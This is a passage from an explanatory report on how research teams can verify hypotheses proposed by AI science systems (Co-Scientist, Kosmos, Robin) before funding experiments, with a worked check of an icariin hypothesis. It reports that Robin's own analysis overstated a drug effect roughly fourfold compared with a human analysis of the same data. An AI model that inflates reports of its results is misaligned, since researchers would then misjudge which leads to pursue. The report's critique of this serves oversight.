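How strict a literature filter should be depends on how much it costs to test a hypothesis. Suppose a system proposes 100 hypotheses, 10 of them true. A strict filter might keep 3 of the true ones and 9 of the false ones, while a lenient filter keeps 9 true and 45 false. The lenient filter finds six more true hypotheses but requires 42 more tests, or seven for each additional true hypothesis. That would be cheap for tests that take a week of work with cells in a dish, but unaffordable for clinical trials.

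Kane and Kimmelman argue that people who study reproducibility pay too little attention to true hypotheses that get abandoned. Later experiments can expose a false hypothesis, but they are unlikely to recover a true one that nobody pursues. Scientists also have less reason to repeat an experiment that found no effect. The loss is likely to be greatest for neglected diseases and childhood cancers, where there may be no competing laboratory to pick up the idea.

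Labeling an unsupported idea instead of deleting it, as in the icariin explanation, avoids much of this loss. Co-Scientist also did this reasonably well for KIRA6, a compound it proposed for leukemia. According to its review, other researchers had already explored the compound's target in leukemia, but not with KIRA6 itself, and the idea was only moderately novel.

A claim that contradicts the literature needs a justification as well as a label. Co-Scientist's default criteria require that any conflict between a hypothesis and earlier work be stated and justified, which seems right given how often earlier work fails to replicate. But readers may stop noticing warnings if half the sentences in an explanation carry one, so it probably makes sense to save the most prominent labels for the steps on which the hypothesis depends.

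### What human genetics can add

Some people are born with variants that make a gene more or less active. If those people get a disease unusually often or rarely, the gene probably helps cause or prevent it. This evidence comes from people rather than mice, and doesn't depend on whether an earlier laboratory experiment was right.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, tested whether it predicts which drugs succeed. They matched 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease with a large collection of links between genes and traits. A pair had genetic support if the target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar trait, which was true of 7.3% of the pairs. They then calculated

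relative success = success rate with genetic support ÷ success rate without it.

Relative success from phase 1 trials to market was 2.6. It was 3.7 when the evidence came from a catalog of mostly rare inherited diseases, for which the responsible gene is usually clearer.

Most drugs with genetic support still fail. If 9% of programs without it reach the market, a ratio of 2.6 means that about 23% of those with it do. These programs had already reached clinical trials, so the ratio doesn't give the odds that a newly discovered gene will make a good target. For type 2 diabetes, 4 of the 19 genes with strong inherited effects are targets of drugs on the market. Before 2020, large surveys of common variants had linked 217 genes to the disease. Excluding genes that also had the stronger kind of evidence, only one of these was the target of a marketed drug.

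Researchers disagree about how well the ratio predicts future success. Most of the genetic evidence in the study by Minikel and colleagues appeared after the drug program had started. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, a review that discusses earlier studies of this kind, says it is unclear how much such evidence would raise the odds for a program that has yet to begin. But *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for genes behind inherited diseases. The 2.6 figure has also been hard for others to check because it relies on proprietary data, a problem that the open software described in *ct-validation* is meant to fix.

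Genetics can test the link between the gene and the disease in a mechanistic explanation, but not whether the drug reaches the protein or what happens in between. The analysis also ignored whether a variant raises or lowers the gene's activity, so a target could count as genetically supported even if the drug changed its activity in the wrong direction. A lack of genetic support is weak evidence against a hypothesis, since only 4.8% of the pairs in active clinical development have any.

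### Comparing a result with chance

If a hypothesis makes a prediction about existing data, researchers can check how often a random guess would do as well. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) did this for three hypotheses that particular genes predict how cells or patients respond to radiation. The hypotheses came from Kosmos, the system whose developers arranged the audit of 102 statements. Nusrat and Nusrat recalculated each prediction, then repeated the calculation thousands of times with genes picked at random.

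| What Kosmos proposed | Result for its genes | Random choices that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Five DNA damage genes predict how strongly cells activate genes controlled by p53, a protein that responds to such damage | Correlation of −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 breast cancer cell lines | 34.1% |
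| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group | Correlation of 0.70 in the same 16 lines | 0.39% |
| Twelve genes predict which prostate cancers return after treatment | Concordance of 0.613 in 248 patients (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 1.7% |

Nusrat and Nusrat classed the CDO1 result as supported, the p53 result as false, and the prostate result as uncertain. The twelve genes ranked patients better than most random sets did, but about 37% of random sets produced at least as large a difference in risk between patients with high and low scores. Many groups of genes reflect how fast a tumor is growing, so the twelve may just be another measure of growth rate.

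The p53 hypothesis shows why a plausible mechanism isn't enough. Cells need to detect DNA damage before p53 responds, and Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that Kosmos built its account on that biology. But in these data, the genes in the hypothesis did no better than random ones.

"False" is too strong a verdict, though, because no result from four cell lines could have passed the study's test. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, so about 8% of random gene sets would match even a perfect correlation in one direction or the other, and the study required a figure below 5%. It is fairer to conclude that the data couldn't support the hypothesis.

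The CDO1 result may be weaker than it looks, because Nusrat and Nusrat used the same data that Kosmos had analyzed. If Kosmos chose CDO1 because it stood out in those data, it would naturally beat most random genes there. Even so, 39 of the 10,000 random genes did at least as well. A new set of breast cancer cells would be a much better test.

A similar test would work for written explanations. A team could replace the drug in its question with randomly chosen drugs and ask the system to explain those connections instead. If the system gives equally convincing mechanisms for the random drugs, the original mechanism is little evidence about the original drug.

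### Leukemia cells and Co-Scientist

Gottweis and colleagues tested some of Co-Scientist's proposals for acute myeloid leukemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists picked five of the 30 top-ranked drugs, favoring those that act on several processes involved in relapse. Three of the five inhibited leukemia cells in a dish.

One of those three, binimetinib, shows how little that can mean for patients. It was effective at very low concentrations in most of the leukemia cell lines, but an earlier clinical trial had found that it did little on its own for patients whose AML had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested using it in newly diagnosed patients instead, which is a different hypothesis that tests in these cell lines can't settle.

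The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence in AML. Experts selected three from the top of the list, and only KIRA6 had a strong effect. The table gives the concentration that halved cell growth, so a lower number means more sensitive cells.

| Cells | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (control cells without AML) | 180 |
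| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasize the 18-fold difference in sensitivity to KIRA6 between KG-1a and the control cells, which suggests that some dose might harm the cancer and spare healthy cells. But HL-60 needed roughly five times as much KIRA6 as the control cells, and MOLM-13 roughly ten times as much, so a dose high enough to treat them might do more damage to healthy cells. The growth measurements also don't show that KIRA6 works by blocking IRE1α, the protein named in the hypothesis.

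It is hard to say how much Co-Scientist contributed to these results. Experts chose which candidates to test, and the reported experiments include no comparison with drugs that oncologists picked without the system or with drugs picked at random. Such a comparison matters because many drugs can slow the growth of cancer cells in a dish.

### Liver organoids

*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) did include a small comparison. The team asked Co-Scientist which proteins that control gene activity might be involved in liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver damage. It suggested three types, and one of the scientists picked two others after reading the literature. The team then tested drugs against all five in liver organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human stem cells.

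Drugs against two of the three targets Co-Scientist suggested reduced scarring, but drugs against the scientist's two targets did not. With only five targets, a split like this would happen by chance about 30% of the time. The result for EZH2, one of the scientist's choices, is still interesting because papers had reported that drugs blocking it reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. Either the mouse results don't carry over to human tissue or the organoids lack something that matters, and the study doesn't show which.

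The most promising drug was vorinostat, which US regulators have already approved for cancer. It wasn't a complete surprise, since a few earlier experiments had found that it reduced liver fibrosis in rodents. The result could be different in a patient's liver for two reasons. The organoids have no immune cells, which play an important part in many liver diseases. And the researchers added each drug at the same time as the protein that triggers scarring, so they tested whether the drug prevents new scars. Most patients would need a drug that works on a liver that is already scarred.

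### Robin and the retina

Robin, from the research organization FutureHouse, handles more of the process, including the data analysis. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked the system for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. It reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms that a laboratory could study. It chose one involving the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina that swallow debris. It then drew on about 400 papers to propose 30 drugs that might make these cells swallow more.

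Experts had less direct control over the selection than they did with Co-Scientist. A language model ranked the 30 drugs by comparing them in pairs, using a prompt based on comparisons that experts had made. On average, 7.25 of its top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. When shown the same pair twice, the experts made the same choice only 61% of the time, compared with 88% for the model.

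The team tested the top five, and one of them, Y-27632, increased swallowing. Robin's literature search had already found a single paper reporting that this compound helps such cells, but applying it to dry macular degeneration was new. After a second round of ten drugs, the best result came from ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that acts on the same target.

Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, but a person's analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The methods were similar, except that the person subtracted a background signal. Ghareeb and colleagues describe that signal as minimal, so subtracting it can't easily explain a fourfold gap. Both analyses found an increase, but a reader who saw only Robin's figure would expect a far stronger drug.

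The experiment also differed slightly from Robin's proposal, which was to feed the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, the material they clear away in the eye. The researchers used fluorescent beads instead because those were available. They kept the cells in a fixed concentration of ripasudil for about four hours, which can't show whether a patient's retina would get enough of the drug. A May 2026 update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports a further test in retinal cells taken from people. That makes the effect on swallowing more credible, but nobody has yet shown that more swallowing would slow vision loss.

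*Nature* published papers on both systems in May 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), both teams acknowledge that their drugs would need further preclinical work and clinical trials.

### Baricitinib, from a graph to a trial

Baricitinib has been through that whole process. In a February 2020 letter to *The Lancet*, Richardson and colleagues, most of them at the company BenevolentAI, proposed this rheumatoid arthritis drug as a potential treatment for COVID-19. They had used a knowledge graph to look for existing drugs that might help, and reasoned that baricitinib might both calm inflammation and block AAK1, a protein that helps viruses get into cells. The disease was only a few weeks old, so no paper could have reported that baricitinib helped patients who had it, and a strict checker would have rejected the claim.

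Large trials later found that the drug does help. In RECOVERY, a British trial with 8,156 hospital patients, 12% of those assigned to baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who received only usual care.

But the trial didn't test the explanation for why the drug works. Baricitinib's benefit could come entirely from reducing inflammation, an effect doctors already knew about from arthritis, even if the drug never kept the virus out of cells. To find out whether AAK1 matters, researchers could compare baricitinib with a drug that reduces inflammation in the same way but doesn't inhibit AAK1.

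## How should a team check an explanation before acting on it?

A team should first check the claims that would change its decision if they were wrong, then choose an experiment that could refute the weakest one. Checking one explanation takes hours, while an animal experiment takes weeks or months. In the icariin explanation, there turns out to be very little evidence for the main biological premise, and a sentence that sounds like a careful caveat is probably wrong.

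### Seven steps

The team should begin the record with the decision it has to make, such as "Should we spend three months testing icariin in rats?" It then works through seven steps.

1. *Split the explanation into claims.* Give each link its own line and the whole chain another, because splitting "A because B" can lose the "because". Add any premise that the argument needs but the text leaves out.
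2. *Confirm each reference.* Look up the title and the PMID together, since a valid PMID can lead to the wrong paper. Check for retractions in a database instead of asking a model, and write down the date.
3. *Read the supporting passage.* Copy it into the record so that a second person can judge the same words. If the paper credits the finding to an earlier paper, read that one too.
4. *Compare direction, species and context.* Does the drug raise or lower the protein's activity? Did the researchers use cells, mice or patients, and did they give the drug before or after the damage? Did they test this compound or a related one?
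5. *Search for contrary evidence.* Search for each important link separately, and use other names for the disease and its animal models.
6. *Mark every bridging inference.* It needs a label even if each citation is accurate.
7. *Name an experiment that could refute the weakest step.* Write down in advance which result would count against it.

People should direct the search for contrary evidence and the choice of experiment, because models seldom do either unprompted. In a survey reported in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that an effect doesn't exist, though a model might do it well if asked. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, so the person who proposed a hypothesis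 shouldn't be the only one looking for evidence against it.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the whole procedure leads to better decisions. The evidence for the separate steps is uneven.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Split the claims | Measured for medical answers, but not for drug mechanisms |
| Confirm references | Measured: database lookups catch invented PMIDs and most retractions |
| Read the passage | Partly measured: even trained readers often disagree, and nobody has counted the bad decisions that reading prevents |
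| Compare direction, species and context | Judgment, based on known failures such as dopamine infusions for Parkinson's disease |
| Search for contrary evidence | Judgment |
| Mark inferences | Partly measured: syntheses did worst in the Kosmos audit, but nobody has tested whether labels help |
| Name an experiment | Judgment |

### Checking the icariin explanation

The explanation, as Tyagin and colleagues published it, mentions "the studies on MPTP-lesioned primates" and a study of social withdrawal but gives no titles or PMIDs, so a reader has to work out which papers it used.

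The claim that icariin protects dopamine neurons has good support in mice. *The neuroprotective effects of icariin on ageing, various neurological, neuropsychiatric disorders* (Li, Sethi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which icariin reduced the loss of these neurons in mice given the toxin MPTP. The researchers started icariin three days before the toxin, so they tested prevention, whereas a patient with vascular dementia already has brain damage. The review also notes that icariin can enter the brain but that the body absorbs little of a swallowed dose, so a dose that works in mice may be hard to match in people.

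The claim about primates closely matches a sentence in the abstract of *Neuroimaging Analysis of the Dopamine Basis for Apathetic Behaviors* (Tian, Xia and colleagues, 2015). That sentence describes the group's earlier work, which linked apathy in monkeys to a dopamine pathway that ends in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. The 2015 study looked at other parts of the brain, so a checker should read the earlier paper too. The abstract also calls dopamine's role in apathy "elusive", a caution the explanation leaves out.

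The evidence on social withdrawal probably comes from *Social Withdrawal of Persons With Vascular Dementia* (2013), which studied 36 patients living in institutions. It found an association but didn't test a treatment.

A team that searches for contrary evidence will find some in rats. *What can rodent models tell us about apathy and associated neuropsychiatric symptoms*, a review of research on Parkinson's disease, describes rats that had lost 60–70% of the dopamine input to the nucleus accumbens but showed no loss of motivation. According to the review, motivation falls only when the loss of input is complete or nearly complete. Partial damage to a neighboring dopamine pathway did reduce motivation, so these results are stronger evidence against the pathway in the explanation than against a role for dopamine in general.

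*Neuropsychiatric Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, another review, reports the same contrast between the two pathways in rats. It may describe the same experiments, so a team shouldn't count the two reviews as independent evidence. It also reports that drugs acting on systems other than dopamine can make monkeys apathetic, so apathy in a patient doesn't prove a dopamine problem.

### The caveat that was wrong

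According to the explanation, there is "no direct evidence" of icariin's effects on vascular dementia. But the icariin review by Li and colleagues cites an experiment in which icariin improved learning and memory in rats after researchers tied off both carotid arteries, which supply the brain. *Icariside II Ameliorates Cognitive Impairments Induced by Chronic Cerebral Hypoperfusion* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2018) describes this operation as a generally accepted model of vascular dementia. The caveat may still be true of patients, but it is misleading about the research as a whole.

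In one of the rat experiments, researchers waited a month after the operation, then gave icariin for three months. The treated rats were better at learning the position of a hidden platform in a water maze. The researchers attributed this to icariin's antioxidant effects and its effects on circulation and acetylcholine, another chemical messenger. In 2015, a second research group reported finding less beta-amyloid, a protein fragment that also builds up in Alzheimer's disease. Neither group mentions dopamine in its abstract.

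The hypothesis therefore looks more promising after the check, even though its explanation looks worse. Icariin might help people with vascular dementia for reasons unrelated to dopamine or apathy. A team would have missed this evidence if it had rejected the hypothesis because of the weak explanation. Trusting the explanation would have led the team to measure the wrong things.

A simple search could easily miss the rat experiments. The icariin review discusses the result under Alzheimer's disease, and one abstract uses "chronic cerebral hypoperfusion" (a lasting shortage of blood flow to the brain) without mentioning vascular dementia. But the 2015 abstract names both icariin and vascular dementia. HGCR links concepts that share an abstract, so its graph should probably have contained a direct link between them. It isn't clear why that link is missing from the explanation.

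The paper by Yin and colleagues could also mislead someone who only skimmed it, because they tested icariside II, a different compound from the same group of plants. Their results belong in the record as background on the rat model, not as evidence about icariin.

### The resulting record

The table gives a shortened record, including the unstated premise about dopamine in vascular dementia.

| Claim | Evidence | Context | Verdict |
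|---|---|---|---|
| Icariin protects dopamine neurons | Experiment in the review by Li and colleagues | Mice, with icariin given before the toxin | Supported for prevention in mice |
| Icariin alters two cell-survival pathways | The same experiment | Mice and cultured cells; icariin activates both pathways, but the explanation gives no direction | Supported |
| Dopamine dysfunction contributes to apathy | Earlier work that Tian and colleagues describe | Monkeys given a toxin | Supported; results in rats conflict |
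| Apathy is common in vascular dementia | A survey that found it in 65% of patients | Patients, especially those with disease of the small blood vessels | Supported |
| Apathy predicts social withdrawal | *Social Withdrawal of Persons With Vascular Dementia* | 36 patients in institutions | Supported as an association |
| There is no direct evidence about icariin and vascular dementia | Rats with tied-off carotid arteries | Tests of learning and memory | Contradicted, if animal models count |
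| **Loss of dopamine causes apathy in vascular dementia** | None in the explanation; the expert reviewer gave no reference | Evidence comes from models of Parkinson's disease | **Unsupported; weakest step** |
| Icariin promotes dopamine signaling | Treated mice kept more dopamine | The amount of dopamine is not the same as signaling | Inference |
| Icariin reduces apathy in vascular dementia | None | The rat experiments tested memory, not motivation | Bridging inference |
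| Less apathy would mean less withdrawal | An association only | No treatment tested | Inference |
| Icariin slows vascular dementia | Rat experiments that point to other mechanisms | Not part of the dopamine argument | Bridging inference |

A full record would also include the exact passages, the search terms, the checker's name and each paper's retraction status. The table omits retraction status because it can change, so the team should look it up just before committing money.

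The "unsupported" label in the seventh row applies to the explanation as written. A specialist may know of a brain-imaging study that fills the gap, and the team can use the row to ask for the specific evidence that is missing.

### An experiment that could refute the weakest step

Vascular dementia results mainly from a poor blood supply to the brain, according to *Protective Potentials of Natural Products Against Vascular Dementia*, a review of animal and laboratory studies. Parkinson's disease involves the loss of dopamine neurons in particular, so a team can't assume that apathy has the same cause in both diseases.

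If no study has compared dopamine function in vascular dementia patients with and without apathy, the team could use the rat model to test the dopamine premise and icariin together. It could compare three groups: healthy rats that had a sham operation, rats with tied-off arteries, and rats with tied-off arteries that also received icariin. It would measure dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and how hard the rats work for sugar water, a common test of motivation.

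| Result | What the team should conclude |
|---|---|
| The operation doesn't reduce motivation | This model can't test the explanation |
| The operation reduces motivation but not dopamine | The dopamine premise fails in this model |
| The operation reduces both, and icariin restores neither | Icariin doesn't work as proposed, at least at this dose |
| Icariin restores motivation but not dopamine | Icariin may help through another mechanism |
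| Icariin restores both | The explanation survives, but dopamine may not be the cause |

The team could save money by starting with the two groups that don't receive icariin. If the operation leaves dopamine unchanged, the team would have no reason to test whether icariin restores it.

The rats also have to be able to move normally, or the team could mistake weakness for apathy. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, rats with tied-off arteries swam as fast as the others, which is encouraging. That experiment used 13 rats per group and ran for 37 days after surgery, which suggests a rough minimum for each. The number of rats needed depends on how large a change in motivation the team wants to detect.

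In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the Stanford data scientist James Zou says that lab automation is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that animal work is much harder to automate. For a hypothesis like this one, a few hours of reading will probably remain much cheaper than the experiment.

### What checking costs

Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert takes 15 minutes to read a full paper. The icariin record draws on about nine papers, so reading them would take about two and a quarter hours. Finding them, searching for contrary evidence and designing the experiment could easily take the rest of a working day.

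Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers in an average run, so a person would need

1,500 × 15 minutes = 375 hours

to read them all. That is more than two months at the 174 working hours a month that Mitchener's group assumes. An average run also includes 166 data analyses. At two hours each, repeating them would take another 332 hours, for a total of 707 hours, or about four months. This is essentially how the group estimated that one run does 4.1 months of expert work. A team that repeated everything would therefore save no time at all.

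Most of the papers behind a report's claims don't matter to any one decision. If a report contains 100 claims and each requires reading one paper, the reading would take 25 hours. A team could do that for an expensive project, but not for every idea a system produces.

Suppose a check takes 8 hours and the experiment takes 400. If more than one check in 50 stops a doomed experiment, checking saves more time than it uses. This calculation leaves out the harm of wrongly dropping a good hypothesis.

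### Random samples and decisive claims

A team that can't check everything could check a random sample. Suppose a share p of a system's claims are wrong. The chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen claims is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean sample. This bound is close to 3 ÷ n.

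| Claims checked, with no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Reading time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.5 hours |
| 30 | 9.5% | 7.5 hours |
| 60 | 4.9% | 15 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 25 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 75 hours |

A system that gets a quarter of its claims wrong can therefore still pass a check of ten claims. The bound also assumes that the checker catches every error. If the checker misses 30% of them, the bound rises to about 4.3 ÷ n, or 14% when the checker finds no errors in 30 claims. It rises further if the claims come from only a few explanations, because errors in the same explanation often share a cause.

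A team will often find errors. If 18% of claims are wrong, which is roughly the rate for Kosmos's literature statements, a random sample of 30 claims has about a 0.3% chance of containing no errors. If the team finds 3 errors in 30 claims, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

Checking a random sample of claims is a poor way to decide on one hypothesis. Suppose a report has 100 claims and the decision depends on 5 of them. A random sample of 30 would miss any given one of the five 70% of the time and include all five only about once in 500 tries. Reading one paper for each of the five would take 75 minutes.

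The team can find the decisive claims by asking of each one, "If this were false, would we still run the experiment?" For icariin, an error about a cell-survival pathway would probably change little, but an error about dopamine in vascular dementia would change what the team measures and perhaps whether it runs the experiment.

The decisive claims in an explanation are often the newest and most speculative, so checking them first doesn't reveal the system's overall error rate. A team that uses the same system every month needs to fully check the decisive claims in each explanation and also check a random sample of claims from many explanations to see whether the system is getting better or worse.

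The order of the checks also affects how long they take. Suppose an explanation has five routine claims that each take 15 minutes to check and have a 5% chance of failing, and one doubtful claim that takes an hour and has a 50% chance of failing. If the team stops at the first failure, checking takes 114 minutes on average when it starts with the routine claims and 94 minutes when it starts with the doubtful one.

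### More ideas than anyone can test

Time for checking is scarce partly because AI has made hypotheses easier to produce. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists and found that 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25% had a smaller one. Hall reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. The survey covered many fields and recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, so the figures may not apply to drug discovery. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

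The scientists in the survey saved nearly seven hours a week on average by using AI. Among those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. A quarter of seven hours is 1 hour 45 minutes, enough to read seven papers, which would cover the decisive claims in one or perhaps two explanations.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 1,819 academic scientists followed up in the chat on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests. Some of these follow-ups asked ChatGPT to clarify or revise the output rather than check it. The scientists may have checked other answers outside the chat, so the share they never checked could be much less than two-thirds.

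A team with limited time can check explanations in two stages. Suppose it receives 20 explanations a month, has 40 hours to check them and can run two experiments. Checking every explanation for six hours would take 120 hours, so the team could instead spend one hour on the weakest step of each, then five more hours on each of the four most promising. This takes 40 hours and gives the team four well-checked candidates for the two experiments.

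A one-hour check risks favoring familiar ideas because more papers support them. Codreanu and colleagues found signs that scientists who use AI already lean toward safer questions, and the scientists Evans surveyed cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. A team could reserve some of its cheaper experiments for hypotheses that have an unsupported step but no strong evidence against them.

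### What regulators require

The main US and European documents on AI in medicine leave most of this checking to the company during early discovery. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance in January 2025 on using AI to support regulatory decisions about drugs, but excluded drug discovery. Drafts can change, so a team should check for a newer version before relying on the exclusion.

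The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A general-purpose chatbot isn't exempt just because a laboratory uses it, but most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the developer.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), in its 2024 reflection paper on AI, considers the regulatory risk of using AI in drug discovery low, because a poor result at this stage mainly hurts the company. But if a company submits the results as part of its evidence for review, the EMA expects the company to follow the principles for nonclinical development, the laboratory and animal work that supports human trials. The principles that the EMA and FDA published together in January 2026 cover broader good practice, such as documenting data and matching the amount of checking to the risk.

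The record for icariin would start as a planning document. It could become relevant to a regulator if the company later used the AI analysis to justify a dose, a choice of patients or a claim about how the drug works. The company would then need the original experimental data, since a well-written explanation can't replace them. Saving the passages, search dates and model version during the check is much easier than reconstructing them years later.
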